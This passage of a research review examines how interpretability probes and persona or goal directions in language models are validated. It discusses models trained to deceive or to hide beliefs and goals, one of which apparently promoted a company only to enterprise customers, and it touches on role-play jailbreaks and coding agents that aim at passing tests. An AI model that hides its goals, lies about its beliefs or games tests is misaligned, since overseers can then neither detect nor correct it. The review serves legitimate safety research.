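All these tests depend on labels, and we can't label a statement honest or dishonest without knowing what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model asserts it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model could not have succeeded in training without learning it.

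Smith and colleagues describe cases that undermine labeling a model's false answers as deceptive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, much as an opossum plays dead without intending to fool anyone. Role-play is also hard to label. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and steady voice in its reply, as if writing a scene. It lied within the story, but it may not have believed there was a president to deceive.

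Prompts can also change the belief that the label relies on. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it maintained this under most questioning, though it dropped more fanciful identities as soon as they questioned it. They conclude that Gemini may sincerely have believed it was Qwen. If so, a data set that labelled its answer as a lie would count a probe as wrong for correctly classifying the answer as honest.

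Cooney reviewed seven families of publicly available models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For his own models, he kept only examples in which the written reasoning stated the belief, then tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For instance, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman should choose feminine endings when translating the user's sentence into French. The models based on Qwen 3.6 applied their secret belief about gender in 78 per cent of such tasks, compared with 60 per cent for those based on Qwen 3.5.

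This is better evidence than most, but as Cooney points out, it is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that researchers can detect without the probe. If a model hid a belief in its reasoning and in every task, researchers would have no labelled lies from it and could not calculate a probe's AUROC on it.

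## Goals and character: states of one model, traits across models

Labelling a model's goals is harder than labelling its lies, because a researcher has to know what the model's behaviour is for rather than what the model believes. Suppose a coding agent edits a program until all the tests pass. The agent's goal could be a working program, passing tests or the user's approval, and it would make the same edits in each case. These goals would lead to different edits only in unusual situations, such as when one of the tests is wrong.

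Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for attributing goals to AI agents. Behaviour alone is a poor guide because an agent that misses a target may lack the ability to reach it, and an agent with an unwanted goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal. An observer with full control of an agent's environment could in principle work out its goal, but only by assuming that the agent optimises perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments.

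The word "goal" also covers several things in research on language models:

- A *described* goal appears in a text, as when a thief in a story wants a diamond.
- An *assigned* goal comes from the prompt, as when the user tells an agent to reach a green square.
- A *guiding* goal shapes what the model does across many settings, whatever the prompt says.

Researchers can label described and assigned goals by reading the text, but most safety concerns are about guiding goals. A probe for described goals could be perfectly accurate and reveal nothing about guiding ones, because to continue a story about a thief, a model has to represent what the thief wants, whatever the model's own guiding goals are.

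### Differences between people and changes within one

A guiding goal would be a lasting property of a model, like a character trait in a person. Psychologists usually study traits by comparing people, and they disagree about what this shows about any one person. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the example of typing. Anyone who has to type faster makes more errors, but fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because good typists are both quick and accurate.

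To see how both can be true, split each score into the person's own average and a deviation on the day:

y = μ + w

If the deviations are unrelated to the averages, the covariance in a one-day survey is the covariance of the averages plus that of the deviations. Suppose the averages for speed and errors each have a variance of 4, with a covariance of −3.2, and the deviations each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of +0.6. The correlation in the survey is then (−3.2 + 0.6)/(4 + 1) = −0.52, although speed and errors correlate +0.6 from day to day within every typist. A factor analyst could reasonably extract "typing ability" from the survey, but would be wrong to conclude that a typist who speeds up will make fewer errors.

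The psychologist Peter Molenaar turned this into a general criticism of his field in 2004. Findings about differences between people apply to changes within a person only if the process is *ergodic*, which requires that each person's scores have no trend over time and that the same process generates everybody's scores. Molenaar and Campbell argue in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions. *DTVEM-RE* (2026) cites a study of 40 outpatients with anxiety or depression, in which individual patients' symptoms influenced one another in ways that differed substantially from the group pattern.

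In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made the realist case for factors and named the assumption that would let a factor model apply to individuals. This assumption, *local homogeneity*, is that the model has the same form within each person as it has between people. Psychologists cannot check it, because they would have to give one person the same test repeatedly and erase the person's memory each time.

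Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a factor causes differences in a population, it must be a cause in at least one individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a factor score only locates a person relative to others. If John's score for general intelligence is 1, 84 per cent of people score lower. A researcher could lower his score to 0 either by making John less intelligent or by making everybody else more intelligent. Borsboom admits that a purely relative reading is unsatisfying and does not fit how psychologists talk about, for example, genes for intelligence.

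Most activation directions describe changes within one model, because researchers compute them from many inputs to the same network. They can support the claim that a model is further from its usual character in one conversation than in another. They do not by themselves show that one model is more honest than another, since each network has its own coordinates and typical scores. Factors computed from questionnaires given to many models describe differences between models. Such a factor can show that models with higher self-reported caution also tend to have higher self-reported deference, but it does not show that making one model more cautious would make it more deferential.

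A language model starts each new conversation without any memory of the last one, so researchers can run the repeated test that is impossible with people. But the repetitions are independent only if each is run in a separate conversation. Within a conversation, a model's scores can drift or even reverse, as they did for the factuality direction in the opposite-day conversation.

### What 25 models report about themselves

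Language models' answers to personality tests are hard to interpret. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) describes models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". In another study, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences. Lin also questions whether human traits apply to models at all, because anxiety in a person, for example, presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm.

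In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) removed part of this difficulty by writing 300 questions about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. He asked 25 models from 17 developers each question 30 times, always in a new conversation. A factor analysis of 240 of the questions gave five factors, which were nearly identical in the two halves of the data.

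He then collected 2,500 ordinary answers from the same models. Three language models rated all the answers on the five factors, and 151 people rated a sample. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | High scorers say that they | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt and engage | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Withhold judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
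| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Give original, confident opinions | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

On average, self-report correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings. Noise in the ratings cannot explain this, since they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Self-report failed most clearly on guardedness, because human and model raters agreed well about which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Even self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's answers.

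Contreras concludes that what models say about themselves is largely separate from how they behave. The evidence is good for averages, but it comes from only 25 models, several from the same developers, and confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50. The five factors are less certain, because the average answers of 25 models can vary along at most 24 independent axes, however many questions there are. Parallel analysis also extracted too many factors, including 19 small ones that Contreras set aside as products of the method.

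The format of the questions mattered too. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct questions (correlation −0.07). A questionnaire may therefore bring out a way of answering that ordinary requests do not.

Borsboom's point about John also applies to these scores. A model's self-reported guardedness is its position among 25 models available in early 2026. If developers released several models that were more cautious, the original model's standardised score would fall even though its weights had not changed.

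### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Researchers who study character within a single model usually start from a *persona vector*, a difference in mean activations for a trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) computes one for each of 53 traits, using responses to prompts that tell the model either to display the trait or to avoid it. As with the deception probes, the trait and the instruction to display it occur together in these data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats the vectors as a summary of a model's representations, not a full account of the mechanism.

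Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the main dimensions of character instead of choosing traits beforehand. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps:

1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, such as *editor*, *jester* and *hive*.
2. They prompted the model to play each role in five ways and asked it the same 240 questions each time.
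3. They averaged the activations over the responses that fitted the role, which gave a vector for each role.
4. They ran PCA on the role vectors.

Between 4 and 19 components explained 70 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The first component ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. It was very similar in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between models. The model's default character, which was not included in the PCA, lay almost at the consultants' end. On the other leading components, it lay well inside the range of the roles.

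Lu and colleagues then defined the *assistant axis* separately, as the average activation of the default character minus the average over the roles. At the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in every model, so the two were less than 45 degrees apart.

The axis is useful for controlling a model. Lu and colleagues set a minimum score τ along it and changed an activation only if its score was lower:

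h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and an activation scores 3, the formula adds 2v to raise the score to 5. In Qwen and Llama, applying this at several layers cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. But the axis measures distance from the default character, not goodness. *Angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful responses as a demon.

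### How far the axis depends on the list of roles

The first principal component is the direction in which the chosen roles vary most, so a different list of roles can give a different component. Suppose the roles vary independently in how much they resemble an assistant and in the size of the group they speak for. If the variances are 9 and 1 respectively, the first component is resemblance to an assistant and accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. Group size becomes the first component if another list reverses those variances, even though the model is the same.

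Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, came close to running this experiment. They used the same 240 questions but chose 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals (such as a worried parent) to national and global figures (such as the president of the World Bank). The first component now ran from small scale to large. In Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that Lu and colleagues had studied, this component had a cosine of 0.98 with the difference between the large-scale and small-scale roles. The default character sat near the middle level instead of at one end. In two smaller models, the new axis had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the assistant axis.

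A third set of personas, in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), gave a first component that ran from refusal to frustration. The claim that the assistant axis is the main dimension of character therefore depends partly on which personas are chosen. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their set of roles is probably incomplete.

The lists are still compatible. In Qwen and Llama, Lu and colleagues' second component ran roughly from collective to individual roles, which resembles Qin and colleagues' first component. The lists may contain some of the same dimensions in a different order. Steering cannot show which comes first, because moving activations along either axis changes the model's answers in the expected way.

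The assistant axis depends less on the list of roles than the first component does, since one end is always the default character. The other end is still an average over the chosen roles, so if ghosts and bards dominate the list, the axis will partly reflect fantasy. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast only as a measuring scale and says that it is not a unique direction.

Some independent evidence suggests that the default character is special. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) studies how a model playing one persona judges text from another, and tests 23 personas as the reference point. The assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of eight distinctive personas, but ranked between 15th and 22nd for personas that resembled it.

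### Role vectors that are stable but hard to use

In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) checked whether a direction measures its role reliably before asking whether it steers the model. They chose six occupations, including a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a professor of corporate law, which are easy to confuse. The model answered the same 90 questions in every role, 15 of them from that role's own field. Each role vector was the average difference between the model's activations on the same question with and without the role prompt.

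They computed each vector 30 times, then added it to the model's activations while the model answered without a role prompt. An answer counted as a success if another language model judged it coherent and fully in role.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stability: cosine between repeated vectors for one role | 0.90–0.98 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Separation: angle between the lawyer and the law professor | 49–53° | 37° |
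| Consistency: cosine between vectors from inside and outside the field, same role | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| The same, different roles | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Largest gain in successes from steering | 22.8 points | 7.0 points |

By the first three tests, the vectors are good measures in both models. Yet steering raised Qwen's success rate from 9.3 to 32.0 per cent and had little effect on Llama. Llama gained 7 points when it always output the most likely next word, but with random sampling its gain was indistinguishable from zero.

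Llama may still use the information about roles. A vector for the French language, built in the same way, made Qwen answer in fluent French but failed in Llama at every strength, so the problem is not specific to roles. Other researchers have steered the same Llama model with vectors that contrast a trait with its opposite. Even in Qwen, steering never worked better than telling the model its role, and over 30 turns the steered role faded about as fast as the prompted one.

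The stability result is also limited because the 30 repetitions varied the random sampling of answers but not the wording of the prompts. Noël's directions for test awareness were almost perfectly stable until he reworded the prompts.

One shared direction accounted for between 36 and 84 per cent of the squared length of all six role vectors. A factor analyst might call it a general role-playing factor. In Qwen, steering with the shared part alone raised successes by 4.4 points, while steering with the remainder, which was specific to each role, raised them by 16.9.

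### One outcome, two histories

Traits are supposed to last, but a direction can also represent a temporary state. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a direction for *valence*, meaning how good or bad an outcome is for the agent. Researchers have proposed such directions as signs of a model's welfare, so it matters what the directions measure.

In the experiment, a model moves through a maze written out as text. At a fixed point, a wind carries it onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points, and nothing it does can prevent this. In half of the runs, an announcement three steps earlier says which tile it will be. Li and colleagues computed a difference of means between good and bad outcomes, then tested the idea that it measures the valence of what actually happened. They looked for four kinds of validity evidence:

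- **Convergent.** The direction should work equally well whether the maze reports the score as a number or in a sentence.
- **Discriminant.** Once the model knows the outcome, an earlier announcement should make no difference.
- **Nomological.** The score should relate to other quantities as valence would, for example by helping to predict the reward still to come.
- **Causal.** The model's choices should depend on the direction in normal use, as well as respond when somebody pushes activations along it.

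For the first two, they measured how much of a direction's AUROC above 0.5 remained when the setting changed. In Qwen3 4B, a direction from numerical reports had an AUROC of 0.670 on numerical reports and 0.648 on sentences, so it kept 87 per cent (0.148/0.170). A direction from announced outcomes scored 0.830 on announced outcomes and 0.580 on unannounced ones, so it kept only 24 per cent. The table also shows the results after reinforcement learning, in which the model practised mazes for reward.

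| Evidence | Measure | Before maze training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Kept from numbers to sentences | 87% | 97% |
| Discriminant | Kept from announced to unannounced outcomes | 24% | 40% |
| Nomological | Direction's own share of the explained variance in future reward | 4% | 30% |
| Causal | Drop in the announcement's effect on choices when the direction is removed | 2% | 19% |

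The same outcome therefore gave different readings depending on how the model learned of it. In another test, Li and colleagues replayed recorded runs and changed only the announcement, so that a run with a good outcome now included an earlier warning of a bad one. One turn after the wind, this slightly reversed the gap in readings between good and bad outcomes. Swapping the sentence that said where the agent had landed instead removed only 18 per cent of the gap.

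Before training, pushing activations along the direction by a natural amount changed 3.8 per cent of the model's moves, while pushes of the same size in random directions changed at most 1 per cent. An announcement of a bad outcome changed about 41 per cent of moves, and removing the direction left almost all of the difference between good and bad announcements. The direction could therefore change the model's moves, but the model mostly did not rely on it at the layers tested.

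These findings are evidence against reading the direction as the value of the outcome that occurred. The direction could still represent valence in a broader sense, because some theories of emotion hold that a person's feelings about an outcome depend on what they expected. More simply, the direction may partly track the wording of the announcement, which is still in the model's context. The changes after training come from a single run, but they suggest that training with rewards can turn a direction loosely related to reward into one that predicts reward and influences choices.

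### Looking for the goal itself

Arghal and colleagues made one of the most direct attempts to find a model's goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to walk to a goal square. Its choices got worse when the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as moving right.

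They also put a key on some grids. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the agent fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67 per cent of the time. An observer could describe this as a second goal, a habit from video games in the training data, or a misunderstanding of the task, and the moves alone do not distinguish these.

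Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map from the activations, including the agent's position and the goal's location, along with several steps of the agent's plan. Recovering the map required non-linear probes, so in this case no single direction encoded the goal. The agent's moves broadly agreed with the decoded map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move.

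This is evidence about an assigned goal in one model and one task. The prompt's map also marked the goal square, so a probe that finds its location may be reading the model's representation of the map rather than its representation of the goal. A stronger test would patch the represented goal location from one grid into another and check whether the agent moves there. Even that would not show whether the same representation guides the model when it writes code or answers questions.

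Studies of models trained to have hidden goals come closer to examining goals that guide behavior, because researchers know which goal they trained into the model. But the probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on such models detected false denials of a goal, and an investigator had to name the goal first. The version that promoted Bird Labs did so only for enterprise customers, so its trained goal did not guide it everywhere either. None of these studies has found a direction that shows what a model is pursuing across different prompts and tasks.
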